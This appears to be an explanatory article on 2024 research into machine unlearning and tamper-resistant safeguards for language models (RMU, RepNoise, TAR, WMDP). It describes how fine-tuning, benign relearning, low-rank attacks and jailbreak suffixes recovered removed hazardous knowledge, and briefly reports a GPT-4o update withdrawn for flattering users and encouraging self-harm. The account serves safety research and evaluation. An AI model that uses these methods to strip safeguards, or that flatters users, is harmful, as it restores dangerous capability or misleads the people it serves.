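# How attacks overturned claims of robust unlearning and tamper-resistant safeguards in language models

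## What unlearning and tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to do

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge without retraining it from scratch. A tamper-resistant safeguard is a protection that developers train into a model's weights, meant to survive later changes to those weights. AI safety researchers took up both because they worried that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) could help malicious users prepare biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In 2024 several groups published such methods and reported large drops in hazardous knowledge or strong resistance to modification. Between June and December, other researchers attacked the same methods and recovered most of the lost accuracy. The dispute is largely about where a model stores knowledge and what an attacker has to do to reach it.

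### Learning and refusing

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During pretraining, developers adjust the weights little by little until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) puts that body at trillions of tokens for current models and cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. They acquire hazardous knowledge in the same way.

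Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a bare text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank fine-tuning needs less memory because it freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a small correction BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. The model then computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Anyone with the weights can therefore retrain a fairly large model on modest hardware.

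Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, by showing it examples of good refusals or by rewarding them. It changes how the model responds to a request but need not change what the model knows. Some users get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded or optimized so that the model does not refuse. Users who hold the weights can get around it more directly by fine-tuning the model again on examples in which it complies. This typically takes far less data than teaching the knowledge did, because the model already has the knowledge from pretraining and the attacker only has to change its behaviour. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

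An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers who keep a model on their own servers can add filters that block harmful requests and answers, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. Developers can also withdraw a hosted model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast that case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and could not have been recalled.

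### The ideal behind unlearning

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for unlearning because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that a model no longer has. They introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method, RMU, which disturbs a model's internal activations on hazardous text.

Unlearning needs two collections of data. The forget set holds the data whose knowledge should go, and the retain set holds the data whose knowledge should stay. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, state the usual ideal formally. Let A(D) be the model that a training procedure A produces from data D, and let F be the forget set, a part of D. An unlearning algorithm U takes the data, the forget set and the trained model, and should return a model that matches one trained on everything except F:

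U(D, F, A(D)) ≈ A(D∖F)

In the exact version the two sides have the same probability distribution. (Training involves chance, so even two honest retrainings would not give identical weights.) Nobody can meet that standard for a large language model at an acceptable cost, because it means either repeating the pretraining run or splitting the data in advance and storing many intermediate copies of the model. Practical methods approximate the ideal instead. Many of them fine-tune the model with a double objective, which in its simplest form is

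minimize L<sub>R</sub>(θ) − λ·L<sub>F</sub>(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L<sub>R</sub> and L<sub>F</sub> are its prediction errors on the retain and forget sets, and λ is the strength of the forgetting. A large λ tends to damage the model generally, and a small one leaves the forgetting incomplete. The formula favors bad predictions on the forget set, but a model can predict badly without losing the knowledge.

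For privacy, the forget set is easy to specify because it is the records of the person who asked for deletion. Hazardous knowledge has no such list, so Li and colleagues used samples to represent a whole field. Their biology forget set consists of the research papers from which experts had written the test questions, and their cybersecurity forget set consists of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. They did not give the unlearning method the test questions because they wanted to remove a field of knowledge using limited samples of it.

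Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish these two tasks as data removal and capability control, and think the second is much harder. A model that has lost a specific piece of hazardous information may reconstruct it from the harmless knowledge it kept. Retraining without the forget set is also a less decisive standard here than it is for privacy, because a model that had never seen the papers in that set might still have learned much of their content from textbooks.

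### Hidden and removed knowledge

Suppose a model learned in pretraining that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a developer then makes it unlearn this fact. When a user asks for the capital, the model now answers "Sydney" or produces nonsense. The knowledge may be hidden, meaning the weights still link Australia to Canberra but something between that link and the answer has changed. Or it may be removed, meaning the weights no longer contain the link. Earlier work had left it unclear whether unlearning methods hide knowledge or remove it, so Deeb and Roger (2024) set out to distinguish the two in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

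Questioning the model may not show whether it still holds a fact, but changing its weights sometimes can. Suppose someone briefly fine-tunes the model on recipes, and it starts answering "Canberra" again. The recipes did not contain the fact, so the weights must have held it all along. This return of unlearned knowledge after a little further training is called relearning, and it is informative only when the training text could not have taught the answer. If the fact does not come back, it may be gone, or the tester may not have found the right way to bring it out.

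Shankar and colleagues describe an intermediate state, representation-level attenuation, in which the model's internal representation of the fact is weaker but still present. Some methods do not attempt removal. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, describes methods that intervene while the model is running, for example by corrupting the input or editing activations, and leave the weights and the knowledge they hold unchanged.

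### Three kinds of access

Knowledge hidden in a model may be safe enough if the attacker cannot uncover it. An attacker limited to prompting sends text to a model on a company's servers and reads the replies, perhaps with the probabilities of some tokens. The company can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair the model.

A fine-tuning service gives an attacker more control. The company keeps the weights, but customers can upload training examples and use the resulting model, so an attacker can change the weights without ever seeing them. The company can still screen the examples, and Li and colleagues proposed that it also run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model.

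An attacker with full access to the weights can read and alter activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text), delete or edit weights, and fine-tune for as long as money and patience allow. Tampering means changing the weights or activations, not just the input. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, and so would a thief who copied a closed one. Surveys often classify attackers as black-box, gray-box or white-box instead. Shankar and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the model's architecture or the unlearning method in use, which is different from being a customer of a fine-tuning service.

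Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to withstand attackers who have full access to the model. They may protect a model's refusals or the results of unlearning. RepNoise and TAR, two defences from 2024, were attempts at such safeguards. The protection cannot be absolute, because an attacker who has the relevant documents can train a model on them, whatever the model knew before. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so they see the realistic aim as making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. A claim of tamper resistance therefore means little without a statement of how much data, computation and skill the attacker had.

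### Measuring what a model knows

Most of the claims about hazardous knowledge rest on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Because publishing dangerous material would have helped people who want to misuse it, the writers used proxy questions about knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms a component of the dangerous kind. They also removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive.

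Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points on the 1,273 biology questions and about 1 point on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. In tests by Li and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model that many later experiments also used, scored 63.7% in biology and 44.0% in cybersecurity. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2024, scored 82.2% and 55.3%.

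Testers usually give the model a question with its options and compare the scores it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The highest-scoring letter counts as the answer, so the model does not have to write one. This is quick and avoids disputes over wording, but it records only which letter scored highest. Li and colleagues take a low score on the test to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge for malicious use. They caution that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. Researchers disagree about whether a low score still indicates missing knowledge after someone has trained the model to score low.

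A low WMDP score is also of little use if unlearning has badly damaged the model's other abilities. Testers usually check for this with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge scored in the same way. Li and colleagues paid particular attention to the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous ones, such as virology and computer security, where an imprecise method does the most damage. In their trials of older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, SSD lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 50.2%, but also lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 40.7%. LLMU lowered the biology score by only about four points, while the model's rating on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00. WMDP and MMLU remain the standard pair; *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which proposes a newer unlearning method, reports both.

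### Why the attacker must know the defence

An adaptive attack is a test designed with knowledge of how the defence works. The idea came to machine learning from computer security, through research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack precisely as one that is built after the defence is completely specified, uses what is known about the defence, and is limited only by the threat model (what an attacker may know and do). If the defender then changes the defence, the earlier attack no longer counts as adaptive.

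*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) connects this demand to Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883 and holds that a defender should assume the adversary knows everything about how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, as long as it is easy to replace if it leaks. Assuming this much knowledge is realistic for safeguards in open-weight models, since the method is usually published and the attacker has the weights.

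Research on image classifiers shows why safeguards need to be tested against attackers who know about them. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier labels it wrongly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten schemes from seven papers for detecting such images, and defeated all ten with attacks designed for each. One scheme trained the classifier to put manipulated images into an extra class. On a simple set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images made by an attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the defended classifier, it succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion.

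In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke all of them using only known tools. Most of the developers had run attacks that they described as adaptive, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own.

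The problem is larger for language models in one respect. Work on adversarial images commonly limits the attacker to small changes, measured by the distance between the original and altered images. Tampering with weights has no such natural limit, as long as the model stays useful to the attacker afterwards. A developer who reports that a safeguard withstood some number of fine-tuning steps has tested one of a great many combinations of data, training method and effort.

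## The claims of 2024: RMU, RepNoise and TAR

RMU came out in March 2024 with the WMDP benchmark, followed by RepNoise in May and TAR in August. Li and colleagues built RMU for models that a company hosts on its own servers, while RepNoise and TAR address the harder case of open-weight models.

### RMU: scrambled activations

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activation vector, which the next layer takes as input. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes the model so that these vectors become useless on hazardous text and stay as they were on everything else. For a passage x<sub>F</sub> from the forget set and a passage x<sub>R</sub> from the retain set, it minimizes

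L = ‖h(x<sub>F</sub>) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(x<sub>R</sub>) − h₀(x<sub>R</sub>)‖²

Here h(x) is the activation vector at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀(x) is the vector at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, c sets the length of the target vector c·u, and α weights the second term. The bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance. The first term shrinks as the activations on hazardous text approach the meaningless vector c·u, and the second shrinks as the activations on other text approach those of the original model. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the developer draws u once before training and keeps it constant.

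All hazardous text thus has the same target, so the later layers receive little usable information. But the loss doesn't measure whether the facts remain in the weights. A model could achieve a low loss by learning to add one large vector whenever the text looks hazardous, without removing the facts.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* (2024), a theoretical and experimental study of RMU, found that the first term fails to converge when the activations on hazardous text have a norm larger than c. This makes RMU less effective at the middle and last layers.

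Li and colleagues published two versions of the paper. The one in the proceedings of a 2024 machine-learning conference presents RMU and 3,668 questions. The other presents a closely related method called CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning) and 4,157 questions. CUT has the same two-part loss but a different target, h₀(x<sub>F</sub>) + c·v. To get v, Li and colleagues prompted the frozen model once as a novice in a hazardous subject and once as an expert, then subtracted the expert activation vector from the novice one. They wanted to push the model towards a novice's level of knowledge. RMU uses a random direction instead of v.

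### What Li and colleagues claimed

In the CUT version, the biology and cybersecurity scores after unlearning are close to the 25% that guessing would give. On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered biology from 65.5% to 29.3% and cybersecurity from 42.9% to 24.9%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On the larger Yi-34B, biology fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and cybersecurity from 45.8% to 29.2%, while MMLU fell 3.9 points. Zephyr's starting scores differ slightly from those quoted earlier because the question set differs. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

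RMU did about as well when another group tested it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that introduced TAR, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's biology score fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, which is low but still clearly above chance.

A model may hold knowledge that its answers don't reveal, so Li and colleagues also tested CUT with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained to predict the correct option out of four from the activations at one layer. They trained probes on half of the WMDP questions, tested them on the other half, and repeated this for every layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took to mean that CUT does not merely mask the information. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A linear probe finds only information that the activations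 hold in a simple form, and CUT works by scrambling the activations, so the weights could still contain the facts.

Li and colleagues also tried GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters which, added to a prompt, makes the model comply. They tested it on one biology question and one cybersecurity question that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG overcame both refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one A100 graphics processor. Two prompts are a small sample, and Li and colleagues called the experiment qualitative. GCG was also not designed to attack unlearning. It chooses characters by calculating which changes would bring the wanted answer closer, and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* presents evidence that RMU makes these calculations less useful to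 the attacker. Attacks that work differently may not face this obstacle.

Li and colleagues also tested whether WMDP is a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, using the 122 biology questions they had left out of the benchmark as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, at least when the test is also multiple-choice.

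Unlearning did the most damage in subjects close to the ones being removed. Zephyr's score in college biology barely moved, from 65.3% to 64.6%, but its score in virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. On Yi-34B, computer security fell from 84% to 46%. In a side experiment with harmless subjects, Li and colleagues made Zephyr unlearn law, and its score in jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, dropped from 71.3% to 32.4%. Because of this damage, they suggested that companies give ordinary users the unlearned model and let approved researchers use the original.

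Li and colleagues also conceded that fine-tuning undoes the method. They applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, and then trained it on cybersecurity text until the loss levelled off. Its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered, and they concluded that CUT does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. It is unclear how much this experiment shows about hidden knowledge, because the paper identifies the training text in two different ways. In the body it is the retain corpus, which covers general computing topics such as databases and operating systems and could hardly have taught the model the answers. In a figure caption it is the forget set, which might have taught them afresh. Between June and September 2024, other researchers restored the scores of RMU models with much smaller changes.

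### RepNoise: noise at every layer

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) studied the case that Li and colleagues had set aside, in which an attacker has the weights of a model that refuses harmful requests and fine-tunes it on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The attack succeeds once a measure of harmfulness rises above a threshold φ that the defender has chosen. A defence works if crossing that threshold takes more training steps than the attacker can run.

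Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for a defence, which they took from their own earlier work:

- it should maximize the number of steps that the attacker needs;
- it should leave harmless abilities roughly as they were;
- it should hold against harmful examples that the defender did not use;
- the model should remain trainable on harmless tasks.

The last condition matters for open-weight models in particular, because people download them largely in order to adapt them.

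The RepNoise loss is

L = ℓ<sub>stability</sub> + α·ℓ<sub>noise</sub> − β·ℓ<sub>ascent</sub>

The term ℓ<sub>stability</sub> is the model's prediction error on harmless text, and ℓ<sub>ascent</sub> is its prediction error on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises the second error, so the model gets worse at producing harmful answers. The weights α and β balance the parts. The remaining term is

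ℓ<sub>noise</sub> = KL(p(Z | X) ‖ N(0, I))

where X is a harmful text, Z is its activations, and p(Z | X) is the distribution of those activations. N(0, I) is pure Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. In practice Rosati and colleagues replaced it with a different measure of distance that they could estimate from samples, and applied the loss layer by layer.

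The RepNoise paper justifies its noise term with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another and is zero if the two are independent. A model trained only to predict harmful answers badly may still have activations Z that are rich in information about the harmful text X. Only the last step to the answer is spoiled, and an attacker can repair it quickly. The model computes its output Y from Z, so Y cannot contain more information about X than Z does: I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z). If the activations are noise independent of X, I(X; Z) is zero, so the output contains no information about the harmful text either.

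Rosati and colleagues also give a theorem that links this to the attacker's effort. They treat fine-tuning as a path through the space of possible weights and approximate the probability of reaching a harmful model within a given number of steps. They show that the starting weights that minimize this probability are those that minimize I(X; Z). The argument rests on a simplified version of an earlier formula, and it concerns the harmful texts X in the defender's own collection, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker with different texts.

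### The evidence for RepNoise

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues ran six attacks, fine-tuning the model on 1,000 or 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, at each of three learning rates (a learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). They used a classifier to score how harmful the model's answers were, rather than counting refusals.

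| Defence | Harmfulness before attack | Lowest and highest score after the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 to 0.74 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Higher error on harmful text, without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.77 |
| Security Vectors (the defender controls the fine-tuning) | 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

RepNoise was the only defence that withstood all six attacks. The noise term accounts for most of the difference, since the same loss without it failed against the stronger attacks.

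The classifier does not measure how much knowledge a model contains, however. Rosati and colleagues ran the same attacks on a network with random weights, which contains no knowledge, and it scored between 0.46 and 0.86. They explain that such a model learns to mimic the harmful text it is trained on. A low score for RepNoise therefore shows that the model did not pick up the style and content of the examples, but does not show that it lacks dangerous knowledge.

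The other three conditions also seemed to hold. The MMLU score fell only from 46% to 45%. The defended model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the undefended one, although training on one of them weakened the defence somewhat, and a later attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.27. To test unseen harms, Rosati and colleagues left five categories, such as violence and privacy, out of the defence training and then attacked with examples from them. Harmfulness scores stayed between 0.00 and 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 without a defence.

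Rosati and colleagues also tested which layers the defence depends on. When they froze the first ten layers during defence training, the defence disappeared. Freezing the last dozen layers instead made almost no difference. They concluded that the defence has to be deep, extending to the early layers, to work. They also trained probes to tell from the activations whether a question was harmful. The probes did worse on the RepNoise model than on the original, and they did no better after the RepNoise model was attacked. Rosati and colleagues took this as a sign that the method removes harmful information rather than hiding it. But the probes tested only whether harmful questions could be recognized from the activations, which is different from whether the model knows the answers.

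In their paper's limits section, Rosati and colleagues report that attackers can still defeat RepNoise with higher learning rates and more data, and that it is sensitive to the settings used in defence training. The abstract is less frank, presenting RepNoise as a defence that works even when attackers have the weights. A model defended against harmful question-answering did not resist attacks that trained it to produce toxic text. Even switching from BeaverTails to another set of harmful questions could break the defence. The paper calls the withheld categories "unseen", but they came from the same collection as the training data, so they were a fairly easy test. Attackers choose the data and the learning rate, so these are the obvious attacks to try first. Other researchers tried these attacks and others in December 2024.

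### TAR: rehearsing the attack

TAR (tampering attack resistance) defends against fine-tuning more directly, by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training. Tamirisa and colleagues do this in two phases.

The first phase installs an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge they use what they call Random Mapping, which minimizes

1 − |cos(h(x), r(x))|

on hazardous text, plus the prediction error on retain text. Here h(x) is again the activations, r(x) is a random vector that stays fixed for each token, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. The term is smallest when they line up. RMU sends all hazardous text towards one vector, whereas Random Mapping gives each token its own and applies to every layer. On its own it offers little protection against tampering. It lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's biology score to 27.3%, and fine-tuning attacks raised the score again to 61.6%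 on average.

The second phase solves

min<sub>θ</sub> λ<sub>TR</sub>·E<sub>attack</sub>[L<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ))] + λ<sub>retain</sub>·L<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. E<sub>attack</sub> is the average over several kinds of attack, and the two λ's are weights. The tamper-resistance loss L<sub>TR</sub> is low when the attack has failed. L<sub>retain</sub> adds the prediction error on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those it had after the first phase.

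In each training step, the defender starts from the current weights and fine-tunes them on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At points along the way, the defender measures L<sub>TR</sub> on other hazardous text and works out which change to the attacked weights would lower it. The defender then applies that change to the weights from before the attack, together with a change that protects harmless abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues repeat this 750 times. Working out exactly how a change to the original weights would carry through all 64 steps of the attack would take far too much computation for a model with billions of weights, so they treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

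TAR's technique comes from meta-learning, which is usually used to find starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. TAR uses it to find weights from which an attacker's fine-tuning makes slow progress.

The choice of L<sub>TR</sub> was decisive. Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious option of reversing the attacker's loss, so that the defender maximizes the error that the attacker minimizes. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the error then fell and the attack went on as usual. For hazardous knowledge they therefore maximize entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is ln(128,256) ≈ 11.76, when all of them are equally likely. With this loss the attacker's error stayed high throughout the simulated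 attack. For refusals they use a loss that rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack.

### The evidence for TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 different fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacks varied the data, learning rate, training algorithm and other settings, and ran for 500 steps by default. Two of the biology attacks used text that was not in the defence training. The table gives WMDP accuracy before and after the attacks, and accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to each hazard before any attack.

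| Field | Defence | Unrelated MMLU subjects | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
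| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

This was a large improvement on RMU, and Tamirisa and colleagues claimed to be the first to show that strong tamper resistance may be possible in open-weight language models. TAR lowered MMLU accuracy by 10.6 points on average.

Averages can also understate the risk, because an attacker can try many methods and keep the one that works best. If every successful attack in biology restored the original score of 70.5% and every failed one left it at 28.1%, an average of 35.2% would mean that about four of the 26 attacks had succeeded completely. The real results were less clear-cut, but Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance was uneven against low-rank fine-tuning and against some learning rates not simulated during its training. Attackers with modest hardware are likely to choose low-rank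 fine-tuning, but every attack simulated during training changed all the weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested a type of attack that had broken an earlier version of their defence, in which the attacker trains the model on a mix of harmless and hazardous text. When they left this type out of the simulated attacks used in training the defence, accuracy after such attacks was 58.7%. Including it lowered that figure to 29.7% and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. They see this as good news, since a developer can patch a weakness after finding it. But a patch does not reach the copies that people have already downloaded, and the attacker may find the next weakness first.

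Tamirisa and colleagues made a weaker claim about refusals. After five attacks with a set of 541 harmful conversations, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (The paper's prose gives 61.7%, perhaps from an earlier draft.) Before any tampering, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%, and it scored 6.3 instead of 8.1 on the conversation test MT-Bench. In the same comparison, RepNoise on Llama-2-7B reached 74.5% after the attacks. Rosati and colleagues had obtained a much better result for RepNoise, but with different harmful data and a different measure.

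When TAR withstood an attack and the WMDP score stayed low, the model's accuracy on everything else was low too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they see keeping the model useful as the attacker's responsibility. This loss of accuracy could also affect honest users whose training data contained some hazardous text. Fine-tuning on purely harmless text worked. Training on economics raised the biology-protected model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The general loss of accuracy under attack also makes the low WMDP scores harder to interpret, since a broken model scores near chance even if its weights still contain hazardous knowledge.

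Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge other limits of TAR besides low-rank fine-tuning. They tested it only against fine-tuning on example text, not against jailbreak prompts or other ways of editing weights. They say larger models would need a more efficient procedure, and they accept that attackers can eventually get around any safeguard of this kind.

### How the claim for TAR changed

These TAR results come from the revised paper. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who re-tested the method in December 2024, quote the original release as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning across 28 attackers. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps (500 by default) across at most 26 attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues cite the re-test in the revision, so the revision dates from between December 2024 and February 2025.

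In an appendix, Tamirisa and colleagues describe two errors behind the change. The first was in the retain data, which is meant to preserve the model's general abilities. One collection of instructions and answers in it contained a significant amount of material from the forget set, so the training protected some of the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. This left the released models with a weakness that people could exploit through prompts alone. The weakness disappeared when the team cleaned the collection and trained new models with the same method and settings.

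The second error affected the tampering tests themselves. Fine-tuning goes through its examples in a shuffled order, and a robustness test should try several orders. The software library that loaded the examples ignored the researchers' random seeds and used its own default, so the test attacks repeated only orders from the rehearsed attacks that had trained the defence. After Tamirisa and colleagues corrected this, they ran a 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The attacker's error stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run, but after that the results varied from run to run.

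The new default of 500 steps is therefore about as far as the defence held reliably, but an attacker has no natural reason to stop there. The paper's threat model excludes people who would spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, since they could train their own model. Five hundred steps cover some tens of thousands of short passages, while pretraining covers trillions of tokens, so even ten times as many steps would cost very little in comparison.

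## June to September 2024: small changes bring the scores back

Li and colleagues' own fine-tuning experiment did not show whether the model had kept the knowledge or relearned it from the training text. In June 2024, Hu, Fu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, with experiments that could distinguish between these explanations. They fine-tuned unlearned models on text that was related to the forgotten material but did not contain the answers to the test questions. They call this benign relearning.

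Earlier tests had been less careful. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter and retrained it on the first three books of the series, which directly answer some of the test questions.

Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune the model, either by downloading the weights or through a company's fine-tuning service, but who has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. The researchers tried training on a part of the forget set that didn't contain the tested facts, and on publicly available general information. The figures that follow come from the revised version of their paper.

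### Related text without the answers

The cleanest test used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. A model can know about these authors only from the benchmark's text. Hu and colleagues took a small model, Phi-1.5, that had learned about all 200, and made it unlearn ten of them by gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction error on the text to be forgotten a little with each step. They then fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs that mentioned only one book by each of the ten, and asked it for the titles of the other books.

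One of the invented authors wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Given the first title, the original model named the second, but the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After relearning on text that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", it answered "Le Petit Sultan" again.

The control was a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen the benchmark, trained on the same relearning text. It produced none of the missing titles, while the unlearned model succeeded in 40% of the tests after 30 steps of relearning, so the titles must have come from the unlearned model's weights. After 60 steps, the success rate fell to 20%, and the model was imitating its new training text with titles like "Promise by the River Algiers".

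Hu and colleagues ran a similar test with the Harry Potter books. They trained Llama-2-7B on the novels and on fan discussions, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after the fine-tuning. In both tests, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after longer unlearning. Developers could therefore make the attack harder by unlearning for longer, but prolonged gradient ascent damages the rest of the model.

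The attack also recovered text word for word from a model that had memorized eight paragraphs of one Harry Potter novel and then unlearned them. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about a thousand words of general facts about the three main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing none of the passage. The model again completed some of the sentences exactly. To check that the facts alone could not have taught the passage, they trained the ordinary Llama-2 model on the same facts. Its score for overlap with the novel's wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.145 before and 0.141 after.

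### The same attack on hazardous knowledge

For WMDP, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write general paragraphs about the subjects of 15 questions that the model had unlearned, then used a second pass to delete anything that answered a question. They applied the attack to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B after five unlearning methods. Then they asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the written answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning.

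Relearning also largely reversed low-rank unlearning. The original Zephyr-7B had an average score of 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67, and relearning raised it to 5.20. Relearning raised the score from 1.09 to 5.20 for a method that also trains on the retain set, and from 1.00 to 5.08 for NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent. Hu and colleagues concluded that low-rank unlearning is especially easy to reverse and that developers should be wary of it.

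This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the invented authors. GPT-4's grade reflects how relevant an answer is to the question, so a fluent but mistaken answer could do well. Hu and colleagues also report no control on WMDP that corresponds to the untrained copy of Phi-1.5, and it would be hard to run one, because a model that can read the paragraphs has normally learned some biology already. What they did was vary the relearning text and measure multiple-choice accuracy:

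| Relearning text | WMDP accuracy after gradient ascent |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| General relevant text in German | 43.8% |
| General relevant text in English | 47.8% |

The gibberish result shows that fine-tuning on just any text does not bring the score back. It does not show whether the relevant text restored old knowledge or added some new knowledge, but text written around 15 questions is very unlikely to have taught the model the answers to a benchmark of thousands.

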